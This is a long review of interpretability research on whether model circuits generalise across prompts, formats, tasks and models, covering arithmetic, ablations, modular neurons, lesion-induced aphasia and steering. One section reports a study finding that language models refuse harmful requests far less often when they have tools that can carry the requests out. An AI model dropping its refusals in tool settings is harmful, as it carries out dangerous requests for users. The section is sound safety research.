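| answer named second | answer named first | 0.55 (0.59) | 1.01 (0.85) |
| answer named first | passive | 0.49 (0.52) | 0.85 (0.88) |
| passive | answer named first | 0.35 (0.59) | 0.94 (0.85) |
| two names | three names | 0.42 (0.56) | 0.57 (0.98) |
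| three names | two names | 0.68 (0.73) | 0.98 (0.90) |
| names | letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.78 (0.92) |
| letters | names | 0.60 (0.73) | 0.79 (0.90) |

Rai and colleagues counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall was larger than chance variation in the test prompts could explain. They compared 136 pairs of variants across all tasks and models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. When the variants differed in using names or letters, neither circuit transferred in any of the three models.

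Some changes of wording made no difference. In Llama 3.1, the circuit for sums such as "10 + 50 =" scored 1.00 on questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", and the circuit found on those questions scored 0.97. Other changes had a large effect even though they barely altered the wording. In one task, the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5, the circuit for questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the last box, while the circuit for questions about the last box scored 0.93.

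### What a low score can mean

The simplest interpretation of a low score is that the model uses a different mechanism on the new prompts. The change from names to letters is the best candidate for such a difference. GPT-2 Small answers 99.8% of the letter prompts correctly, so difficulty does not explain the circuit's low score there. The scores in the table come from circuits chosen with gradients, which only approximate each edge's effect. When Rai and colleagues measured the effects in GPT-2 directly, by intervening on one edge at a time, the circuits still failed in both directions (0.62 against 0.90, and 0.65 against 0.94).

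A low score can also mean that the mechanism is the same but the circuit lacks some of its parts. The circuit for three names works on two names, but the circuit for two names fails on three, as we would expect if three names require everything that two names do and more. Two variants may share part of a mechanism even when neither circuit works on the other. The letter prompts may need different early components to read "Person X" and different late ones to write a letter, with a shared step in between that picks out whoever was mentioned only once. The circuits had many edges in common even in the seven pairs where neither transferred. In each pair, the two circuits shared 30% to 48% of their combined edges, compared with 58% for circuits found on two halves of the same variant and an expected 2.6% for random circuits of this size.

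Activation patching could test whether prompts with names and prompts with letters share a step. GPT-2 Small records whether the repeated name came first or second. A researcher could copy this record from a prompt with names into a prompt with letters in the opposite order. If the model then chose the wrong letter, both kinds of prompt would probably depend on the same record.

Finally, the score may be unreliable. When the boxes had colours instead of letters, replacing every edge in Qwen2.5 barely changed its logit difference. This put the denominator of the faithfulness formula close to zero, and one circuit scored 2.49. Rai and colleagues excluded that pair. For GPT-2's name completion, most circuits found with a cruder method of choosing edges scored below 0.3 even on the prompts used to find them, so their failure on other prompts is uninformative.

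Good scores need the same care, because a circuit can seem to transfer when the score it is compared with is low. In GPT-2, the circuit for prompts that name the answer first scores 0.49 on passive prompts, close to the 0.52 scored by the passive prompts' own circuit. But 0.52 is a weak standard, since the circuit for prompts that name the answer second scores 0.85 on the same passive prompts. When the circuits were chosen by direct measurement, the answer-first circuit clearly failed to transfer, scoring 0.60 against 1.02.

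### One circuit, two mechanisms

A circuit found on a varied set of prompts may score well on all of them without being a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and the question about boxes, in equal parts. In Llama 3.1, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Of its edges, 28% belonged to both of the separate circuits, 70% to only one, and 2% to neither. Someone who knew only the mixed circuit's scores could easily have mistaken it for one mechanism serving both tasks. This did not happen in every mixture. With the cruder method, the mixed circuit for the same two tasks scored only 0.08 on boxes.

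To address this, they record which edges seem to matter for each prompt, group prompts with similar records, and then find one circuit per group. The grouping separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. It also mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random groups showed a boundary between the variants in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

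For comparisons within a task, the researchers also gave the method the number of groups, which nobody would know for a new dataset. The groups are best treated as hypotheses about where mechanisms differ that need to be tested with further interventions.

### Sums in words

GPT-2 handles names and letters equally well using partly different circuits, but models often fail at arithmetic when it is written in words. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same problems in digits ("44 + 22 =") and in English, Spanish and Italian words ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"). Median accuracy was 87.4% in digits, 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

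For each model and format, the circuit was the 1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the model's own answers, right or wrong. On average, 14.5% of the neurons in either the digit circuit or the English circuit were in both. The overlap with the digit circuit was 7.8% for Spanish and 6.9% for Italian. Models whose digit and English circuits overlapped more were more accurate in English ($r = 0.75$). The correlation was weaker in Spanish and not statistically significant in Italian.

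The same pattern appeared for individual problems. When a problem written in words hardly engaged the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. The model was more likely to be right when the problem engaged the circuit strongly, but it still often failed. So engaging the circuit seems close to necessary for solving problems written in words, but it isn't sufficient.

This need not conflict with the easy transfer from sums to questions in Llama 3.1. Those questions kept the digits, and the model answered nearly all of them correctly. Number words add a step, since the model has to work out which number "forty-four" stands for before it can use whatever it does with 44.

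De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet explain why overlap predicts success. When they compared several predictors in one model, Llama 3.1, the model's uncertainty about its next token accounted for slightly more of the variation in correctness than circuit overlap did in English (11.9% against 11.0%), and for much more in Spanish (20.4% against 5.3%). After balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers, they could use circuits found in any format, not just digits, to predict success in the others.

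### Refusal in conversation and with tools

How a model can respond may matter as much as how the request is worded. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same harmful requests in two settings. In one, the models could only reply in prose, and in the other, they had tools that could carry out the request and were instructed to use them. Every model refused less often with tools. The refusal rate fell from 94.1% to 9.6% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and from 93.5% to 78.0% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

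When the models had tools, their activations still carried information about whether a request was harmful, but that information led to refusal less often. To test whether the models still recognised harm, the researchers took the average activation on harmful requests in conversations and subtracted the average on harmless ones. The resulting direction still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when the models had tools, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.91. At the same value along this direction, models generally refused less with tools than without them.

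Rodríguez and colleagues then tested whether the same components produced the readout in both settings. For each setting, they selected the neurons in four late layers that contributed more in that setting than in the other, and ablated them. With sets of at least 800 neurons, ablating a setting's own neurons lowered its readout more than ablating the other setting's neurons did, in all seven models with an ordinary architecture. Ablating the selected neurons also had more effect than ablating matched random neurons in every comparison.

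Attention heads gave a much less consistent result. The researchers made 28 comparisons, covering seven models, two settings and sets of either 4 or 16 heads. In 6 of them, random heads lowered the readout more than the selected heads did. In 8, the heads selected for the other setting lowered it more than the setting's own heads did. The head results alone give little reason to think that the two settings rely on different components. The two settings may share heads, or other heads may have compensated for the missing ones.

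The neuron results are good evidence that the readout of harm has partly different causes in the two settings, though Rodríguez and colleagues used only one random set per comparison. The results are weaker evidence about refusal, because the researchers measured how the ablations changed the readout, not whether the model refused. The neuron results did not hold in the eighth model, gpt-oss-20b, although it also refused less with tools. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

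### From one model to another

To compare mechanisms in two models, researchers need a standard for calling them the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which mechanisms in different models might match:

- Function: components in both models do the same job.
- Position: they are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth.
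- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relations: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights or activations.

To say that two models have the same mechanism, we strictly need only a match in function. Other matches, such as in the mechanism's position, its development during training, or its interaction with other components, make the claim more specific and give further reasons to believe it. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, match in all four of these ways. They occur in models of many sizes, tend to sit at similar relative depths, develop along similar paths, and work together with a previous-token head.

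Trott expects a mechanism to recur if its function is closely tied to tokens and to the task of predicting the next one. Looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token is an obvious way to predict what follows, so it isn't surprising that many models learn to do it. We have less reason to expect a component for a human concept such as honesty, because the concept comes from the researcher, not the training task. Trott also considers simple operations promising if they can combine into more abstract ones, as when an induction head matches similar items instead of identical tokens. Such operations could help explain broader behaviour.

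To test the framework, Trott looked for heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The heads appeared at about the same time in every version, after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their positions varied more. In the smallest model, for example, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others.

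The similar timing is good evidence that development was consistent within this family. The very high correlations between the models' training curves (0.95 on average even between different sizes) are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that start low and rise at about the same time will be highly correlated. Trott measured where the heads attended but not what they contributed to predictions, so the study doesn't test whether the heads match in function, which is the most important kind of match. The models also share their training data and basic design, and the heads are about as simple as heads can be. Trott accepts this and describes the study as a minimum test, since if generalisation failed even under these conditions, it would be unlikely to succeed elsewhere.

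More complex mechanisms have generalized less well across more varied models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about 1 billion parameters with different architectures, on tasks that combine several simple operations, and reports that the circuits differ between them. If the same is true of much larger models, a circuit found in Llama 3 would not carry over to GPT-4 or Claude. The paper suggests looking instead for regularities within a class of models. One hypothesis is that mixture-of-experts models build such circuits on previous-token heads. Differences between circuits also matter for claims about broad skills, since several models can all lose mathematical ability after an ablation without sharing a mechanism for it.

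### When can a result carry over?

Medicine and social science have the same problem when a trial in one place is used to make decisions in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call a causal effect transportable if researchers can work out its size in a new population by combining an experiment in the original population with observations of the new one.

Their example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. Suppose a treatment cures 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If half the patients in Los Angeles are older, it cures 20% overall. If 80% of those in New York are older, it should cure $0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 26\%$. In general,

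$$P^*(y \mid \text{do}(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid \text{do}(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

where $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the age group, and the star marks New York. The difference in age doesn't block the transfer, because we can correct for it. But the correction assumes that the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities. If many New Yorkers took another medicine that cancelled its effect, the Los Angeles figures would be wrong for every age group, and no reweighting by age would help.

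A researcher can sometimes use results from one set of prompts to predict an ablation's effect on another. Suppose that ablating a head lowers the logit difference by 2 when the answer comes first in the sentence and by 1 when it comes second. The researcher can predict the average effect on a dataset with a different mix of the two by reweighting these numbers. Reweighting cannot predict the effect on prompts with letters if the model uses other heads to handle letters. The original dataset must also include prompts of the relevant kind. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) lists a similar condition, called positivity, among the requirements for transfer.

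The groups also have to be defined by the right characteristic. Pearl and Bareinboim consider what happens if researchers record language skills instead of age. New Yorkers with a given level of skill may be older than people with the same skill in Los Angeles, and so respond differently to the treatment. Similarly, a result for passive sentences may not transfer between two datasets if the answer is usually mentioned first in one and second in the other.

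Joshi and colleagues see failures of model editing as a predictable result of not examining such assumptions. They ask whether researchers could use transportability criteria to predict, before making an edit, which prompts it should carry over to. So far this is a research proposal, and carrying it out would require knowing which differences between prompts change the mechanism.

The assumptions are even harder to justify between models. Two sets of prompts run through the same weights, but separately trained models might differ in every mechanism. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that when two populations might differ in every mechanism, we can't learn anything about one from an experiment on the other. If components in two models develop similarly or sit in similar relative positions, we have some reason to think the models share a particular mechanism. Repeating the experiment is usually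 safer than relying on that similarity if the second model is open. Outside researchers can't repeat it on a model whose weights are private, and nobody can run it on prompts that haven't been written yet.

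## Can a broad skill such as mathematics or language be traced to a few components?

Most of the mechanisms discussed so far serve a narrow task, such as copying a name or continuing a repeated sequence. Two studies from 2026 make claims about much broader skills. One reports that a model's scores on mathematics tests collapse when it loses five attention heads. The other reports that language and three kinds of reasoning each depend on their own small set of neurons.

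### Five heads and a mathematics test

The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 1,024 attention heads. The obvious way to find the ones that matter most for mathematics is to remove each head in turn, rerun a mathematics test, select the head whose removal lowers the score most, and repeat. Finding five heads this way takes 5,120 runs of the test. Bair and colleagues needed only 100, not counting the runs they used to choose their settings. They used compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique that recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all the numbers are zero.

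For each measurement, they set the outputs of about 20 randomly chosen heads to zero and scored the model on 100 questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. They balanced the random sets so that each head was missing from about the same number of runs. They then described the score on run $i$ as

$$y_i = \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the score with no heads missing, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ was missing from run $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the change in score from removing head $j$. The last term, $\epsilon_i$, covers everything else, including any interaction between heads. A hundred runs give 100 equations for 1,024 unknowns, so many solutions fit equally well. Lasso regression chooses among them by minimising

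$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\,x_j\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |x_j|$$

where $M$ is the number of runs. The second term makes every non-zero $x_j$ costly, so the solution holds as few heads as possible responsible for the low scores. If the runs without a certain head score around 50% and the others around 80%, that head gets a large negative value and most of the rest get zero.

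Bair and colleagues removed the five heads with the most negative values all at once, then tested the model on the full datasets. The arithmetic test is a set of plain sums, and the general score is the average of four benchmarks of common sense, reading, science and academic knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K before and after | Arithmetic before and after | Change in general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.5% → 37.8% | 85.3% → 25.1% | −1.0 |
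| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.7% → 24.8% | 68.3% → 14.7% | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.9% → 10.1% | 51.7% → 49.7% | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.8% → 22.5% | not reported | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82.6% → 22.1% | not reported | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.5% → 31.9% | not reported | −0.7 |

GSM8K scores fell by 23 to 61 points, while general scores fell by about 1 point or less. Searches for other skills gave similar results. Removing five heads lowered scores by 7 to 49 points on short programming problems, 17 to 33 on rhyming, and 22 to 80 on a test of whether the model would produce swear words. In Llama 3.1, the transfer between the two mathematics datasets worked both ways, since removing heads found on Arithmetic lowered the GSM8K score by 37 points.

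The result also passes the basic checks for an ablation. Removing five random heads from Llama 3.1 lowered its GSM8K score by 6 points, with a standard deviation nearly as large, and did not lower its Arithmetic score. Replacing the outputs of the chosen heads with averages instead of zeros still lowered the GSM8K score by 36 points and the Arithmetic score by 55.

The mathematics scores do not support the claim by Bair and colleagues that larger models localise skills more strongly. The largest Llama model lost 52% of its original GSM8K score, the middle one 62% and the smallest 69%. The three Qwen models show no trend. Five heads are a larger share of a small model, which may explain why the smaller Llama models lost more.

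### What the two main heads do

Llama 3.1's mathematical performance depends largely on two attention heads. Removing only head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15 lowered its GSM8K score by 35 points. Bair and colleagues used several search methods and two mathematics datasets to produce seven top-five lists of heads for this model, and both heads appear in all seven.

The lists overlap much less on the other heads. The researchers compared their method, compressed sensing, with a search that removes each head separately and ranks the heads by the damage. Compressed sensing found on average a third of the top five heads in that ranking with 100 runs, and about half with 300. The researchers explain that the differences after the first two heads are small, so the order is mostly noise. This is plausible, but it means that "the five mathematics heads" is not a stable set.

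The heads found on GSM8K and those found on Arithmetic have exactly two in common, so the transfer between datasets mostly shows that both tests depend on the same two heads. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model follows the same pattern, with two shared heads and a large drop on both tests. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the two sets have no heads in common. Removing the five GSM8K heads lowered that model's score on word problems by more than two-thirds but barely affected its arithmetic.

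In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already worked out what the two main heads do in Llama 3, the predecessor of Llama 3.1. When the model reads "226 − 68 =", head 21 in layer 16 attends to "226", head 13 in layer 15 attends to "68", and a third head, in layer 2, attends to the minus sign. Each head copies information from the token it attends to into the last position, where the model produces the answer. To test whether the heads were copying partial results, the researchers blocked all earlier attention into the positions being copied. Performance did not change, so the head that attends to "68" copies information about 68 alone.

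The calculation happens afterwards, in the MLPs. At the last position, a probe could recover the answer only from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, 1.5% of the total, were enough for the model to answer correctly, and most of them followed simple rules. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, or when the result ends in a certain digit. No single rule picks out 158, but the model answers 158 because many rules raise its logit at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it applies to fell by only 29 points on average, from about 95%, because the other rules still raised the logit of the right answer.

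So the two heads supply the numbers, and other components use them to calculate. Removing a calculator's keypad would also stop it from adding, even though the keypad only enters the numbers. This fits Bair and colleagues' own finding that the model did badly when they kept the task-specific heads and removed most of the others. They describe the task-specific heads as necessary but not sufficient.

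The design of their search made this kind of finding likely. It examined only attention heads, so it could not have located a calculation in MLP neurons. It also estimated a separate effect for each head, so it could easily miss redundant ones. Each run left out 2% of heads, so both heads in a given pair were left out together in only about one search out of 25. The search therefore tends to find heads that have no substitute, and a head can be irreplaceable because information has to pass through it, even if the head does little with that information.

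Other studies describe heads that fetch numbers. *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (2024) found heads that attend almost exclusively to operands or to operators. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) broke the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B into simpler units and found a family that fetches operands during simple sums.

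It is unclear whether the two heads are specific to arithmetic. They might copy numbers for any purpose, which the four general benchmarks rarely require. Researchers could remove the heads and ask the model to repeat the first of two numbers, or to say which of two dates is earlier. If it failed, the heads would not be specific to arithmetic, just as Jonas and Kording's "Donkey Kong transistor" was not specific to Donkey Kong.

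### Heads that serve everything, and heads that serve a format

The search sometimes returned heads whose removal damages nearly every skill. In Llama 3.1, removing head 29 in layer 1 lowered scores by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on the general benchmarks. The model then repeated single sentences from its working, and answered every programming question in one dataset with a function that tests for prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and excluded them from the lists of task-specific heads. This is sensible because universal heads aren't specific to mathematics, but it means the tiny losses on general tasks partly reflect how the researchers selected the heads.

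WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, separate searches for the three subjects repeatedly identified the same one or two heads. Removing one of them, in the model's first layer, reduced the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while GSM8K fell by only 1.3 points. These results alone do not show that the head stores the model's hazardous biology knowledge.

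The same removal also reduced the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, from 60.4% to 23.7%, but it did not lower the score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. If the model had lost its knowledge of biology, chemistry and most other academic subjects, its ARC score would almost certainly have dropped too. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head serves a format that WMDP and MMLU share. Those two tests are usually scored by the letter of the chosen option, whereas ARC is usually scored by the wording of each answer, which may be why the ARC score did not drop.

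They found no such format head in the 8-billion-parameter model, but no biology heads there either. Removing the top five heads for biology lowered the score from 72.5% to 72.0%. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that localisation is a "general organizational principle" of transformers. Their method worked for the four skills they chose to focus on, but mostly failed for specialised knowledge in the largest Llama model they tested.

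Format could also affect the mathematics results. Before the edit, Qwen2.5 14B scores 45.8% on GSM8K, far below the 82.6% of the 7-billion-parameter version. A larger model of the same generation is unlikely to be so much worse at school arithmetic, so its answer format may already be lowering its score. Format could also explain some of the 23 points it loses after the edit.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

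Testing a site on many tasks is the natural way to address these problems. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) did this on a much larger scale, with 46 tasks and six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks test language, mostly grammar. Twenty test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. The four domains correspond to separate networks in the human brain, although many of these tasks have never been tested in brain scans.

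Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, for example "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For each MLP neuron, the researchers estimated its importance as

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i - z_i')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the neuron's activations on the two problems, and $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer of the other problem. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference between the problems and the output responds to the neuron. For each task, they kept the top 0.1%, which is between about 1,300 and 2,500 neurons depending on the model.

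They then replaced the activations of neurons found on one task while the model worked on a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. Language neurons were the most selective, with drops of 20.4 points on other language tasks and under half a point elsewhere. For formal-reasoning neurons, accuracy fell by 32.0 points within their domain and 3.0 outside it, and for physical-reasoning neurons, by 16.0 and 4.1. The difference for social reasoning was smaller, 7.9 against 2.0, and not statistically significant.

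These dissociations run in every direction, so differences in difficulty cannot explain them. They are also much broader than the transfer from GSM8K to Arithmetic, because the test task always differs from the task used to find the neurons and the same pattern holds in all six models.

To test whether the datasets themselves create the pattern, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a small model that can do the language tasks but fails at reasoning. Its important neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another, so the prompts alone are not enough to produce the four groups. However, the control cannot show what the neurons in the larger models compute. GPT-2 usually ranked the same answer higher for both problems in a pair, so its output hardly reflected the difference that the method relies on.

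### Misleading a model and disabling it

The 25.9 points measure the effect of replacing the neurons' activations with those from another input, not the effect of removing the neurons. When the model was solving "86 + 15 =", the researchers gave the chosen neurons the activations they have on "86 + 16 =". This method, called activation patching, pushes the model's answer from 101 towards 102. Han and colleagues chose it because setting activations to zero can put a model into an unnatural state, but they acknowledge that the replacement activations are actively misleading. In one model, Qwen2.5 32B, they also tried replacing the activations with averages and with zeros. The table gives the loss of accuracy in points on other tasks in the same domain, with the loss on tasks in other domains in brackets.

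| Neurons for | Value from the other problem | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
| physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

The neurons still matter more within their own domain whichever replacement values are used, so misleading values do not explain the selectivity. But without its top formal-reasoning neurons, the model loses only 6 to 8 points on other formal tasks. Although editing these neurons is a good way to change an answer, the model can usually find the answer without them.

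The domains are also less unified than the word "modular" suggests. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their combined top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. If the sets are equal in size, each task in a same-domain pair shares fewer than a quarter of its top neurons with the other. De Varda and colleagues found a similar overlap between sums in digits and sums in English words. The separation between domains also weakens as the sets grow. In Qwen2.5 32B, giving misleading values to the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1% lowered scores by 43.0 points within a domain and 16.6 points outside it.

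Neurons might also group by topic even if they play no part in reasoning, because problems about feelings share words with one another, as do problems about liquids and metals. Han and colleagues compared how well different measures of task similarity recover the four domains, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, compared with 0.39 for a model that encodes the meaning of whole sentences, 0.12 for simple word counts and 0.04 for Qwen's own token vectors. In a regression that controlled for sentence meaning, tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons, but the estimated effect was 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 under cruder controls.

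All of these controls compare the prompts, but the attribution scores come from the last token before the answer. A late neuron that raises the logits of numbers could therefore rank highly in every arithmetic task, and one that raises those of emotion words could rank highly in several social tasks. This cannot fully explain the grouping, because logic problems have quite different answers from sums and still mostly grouped with them. Shared formats might also contribute, since seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Testing each domain in several formats would help, for instance by asking for emotions as numbers on a scale and putting sums in the template of the physical tasks.

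### Imitating aphasia

If language as a whole has its own neurons, parts of language such as grammar and meaning might too. One way to test this is to compare a damaged model with people who have aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in halting fragments with broken grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. If a model handled grammar and meaning in separate places, damaging the place that handles grammar should make its output resemble Broca's aphasia, and damaging the place that handles meaning should make it resemble Wernicke's.

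*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) argues that damaged language models show recognisable types of aphasia. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) found that disrupting a model that processes images and text in particular ways can reproduce an individual stroke survivor's full mix of naming errors. The main exception was that the model substituted similar-sounding words much less often than patients do.

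*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether different types of aphasia come from different attention heads. The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, tasks that clinicians give patients. They trained a classifier on transcripts of real patients and healthy speakers, with an extra category for output that no human would produce, such as stray brackets and endless loops. For each target type, their search removed heads until the classifier gave that type a probability above 50%, then restored every head it could without losing the effect. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases. Human experts agreed with 90% of the classifier's labels on damaged models' answers. In one case, removing 101 heads from Llama 2 turned its fluent Cinderella story into "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell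 me."

The heads for the two types overlapped. For the same model and story, the Broca and Wernicke sets shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set, and over all pairs the overlap was three times what chance would produce. When removing a head made speech more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too, with a median rank correlation of 0.93.

The damage also carried over to other tasks very unevenly. In 50 of the 54 cases, the model's answers to new prompts showed more signs of aphasia than before. The damaged models typically got 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, compared with 8.5 before the damage. But the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts. A search that ends as soon as one answer looks right can find heads that distort that answer in the desired way without finding heads that serve grammar or meaning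 in general. The damage also extended beyond language. On two subjects from MMLU, the typical lesion cut the probability of the right answer by more than half, though the effect was small in GPT-2 and the Pythia models.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, dispute that damaged models resemble people with aphasia. They damaged five models of about 1 billion parameters by zeroing between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer. They then counted symptoms in the models' answers and in 6,000 texts from people with and without aphasia. Every symptom they looked for appeared in the models, but in proportions and combinations largely unlike those of patients. Some lesions produced symptoms closer to one type of human aphasia than to another. The researchers think that matching a damaged model to the nearest diagnosis hides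 how much its symptoms differ from a patient's.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. It is easier to find one disruption that reproduces a patient's errors than to show that damage to a model typically produces human patterns, especially with thousands of disruptions to choose from. The typical effect of damage is more informative about how a model is organised, and Roll and colleagues found modest differences in it. Damaging an MLP caused at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers, and damaging attention did so in 56.8%. MLP damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, and attention damage to problems with fluency and the sounds of words. Damage to early layers mainly affected grammar and meaning.

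They also do not infer a component's normal function from the effects of a lesion. They treat each lesion as a stress test that shows how a model fails under a certain kind of damage. Their results with larger models support this caution. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing a component from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the difference between attention and MLPs reappeared only when they damaged several layers at once.

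The evidence that language can be separated from reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence that language itself has separable parts. Han and colleagues disturbed grammar in six large models while barely affecting arithmetic, and this held on tasks they had not used to find the neurons. Nobody has yet disturbed grammar and meaning separately as reliably by removing attention heads.

### Does mathematics depend on these heads?

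The weakest of the five claims in the first section holds for the two main heads in Llama 3.1. Removing them lowers scores on two mathematics datasets, while removing random heads does not. The claim that they can control the answer needs a more exact test. If head 21 in layer 16 supplies the first number, copying its output from "50 + 27 =" into "41 + 27 =" should change the answer from 68 to 77. Nikankin and colleagues patched heads between sums, and these heads had large effects. But the researchers tracked the original answers to the two sums, not the answer from combining the first number of one with the second number of the other. In this example, 77 is both the combined answer and an original answer only because both sums have the same second number.

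The best-supported claim is that the unedited model uses these heads. They attend to the operands in ordinary sums. With all the MLPs intact, a circuit containing only these heads and four others preserved 97% of the model's performance on addition, as measured by the logit of the right answer. Two groups also identified the same heads, one by patching short sums and the other by removing heads during word problems. The heads have the same numbers in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which suggests that the newer model inherited them from the older one.

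It is much more doubtful that these heads serve mathematics as a whole. Multiplication needed a circuit of 20 heads to preserve 90% of performance, while addition needed six. Even without all five heads on its list, Llama 3.1 still solved 37.8% of the word problems, nearly half of what it could solve before. Results on GSM8K and Arithmetic are also weak evidence about geometry, proofs or algebra, where copying two numbers to the end of the prompt may hardly matter.

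The general arrangement seems to recur across models. Nikankin and colleagues report similar results for a larger Llama 3 model, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, with a few heads moving the numbers and later MLPs producing the answer. But this may not explain the 60-point loss in Qwen2.5 7B, the most dramatic result in the work of Bair and colleagues. Llama's operand heads are in the middle of the model, while four of the five heads removed from Qwen are in the first two layers, where universal heads usually occur. What these heads contribute to mathematics is unknown.

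## Does steering a model into a behaviour show that it has the ability?

Steering can make a model seem to gain a skill. A researcher adds a vector to the model's activations, the model does something it did not do before, and the researcher concludes that it had the ability all along. Researchers may draw this conclusion from three different results. The steered model may adopt the style of an ability, such as writing "Wait, let me check that". It may solve more problems that were not used to make the vector. Or there may be evidence that the unsteered model already had the ability. Each of these results can occur without the next, because a model can write "wait" without getting more answers right, and it can get more answers right because the vector supplies something new.

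### Making a model backtrack

DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. DeepSeek also trained smaller Qwen and Llama models to imitate it, and these "distilled" models share its habits of expressing doubt, testing examples, and backtracking (dropping one approach and trying another). *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) computed a steering vector for each habit in three distilled models. GPT-4o labelled the habits in the models' working on 500 tasks, and the vector for each habit was the average activation where it occurred, minus the overall average. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector made the models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. The vectors for doubt and example testing had similar effects on those habits.

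The researchers measured the share of tokens that showed each habit, not the share of problems solved. Backtracking helps when the first approach was wrong, but a model that kept abandoning correct approaches would score just as well. The vectors control a style of reasoning, but it is still unclear whether they help the model reason better.

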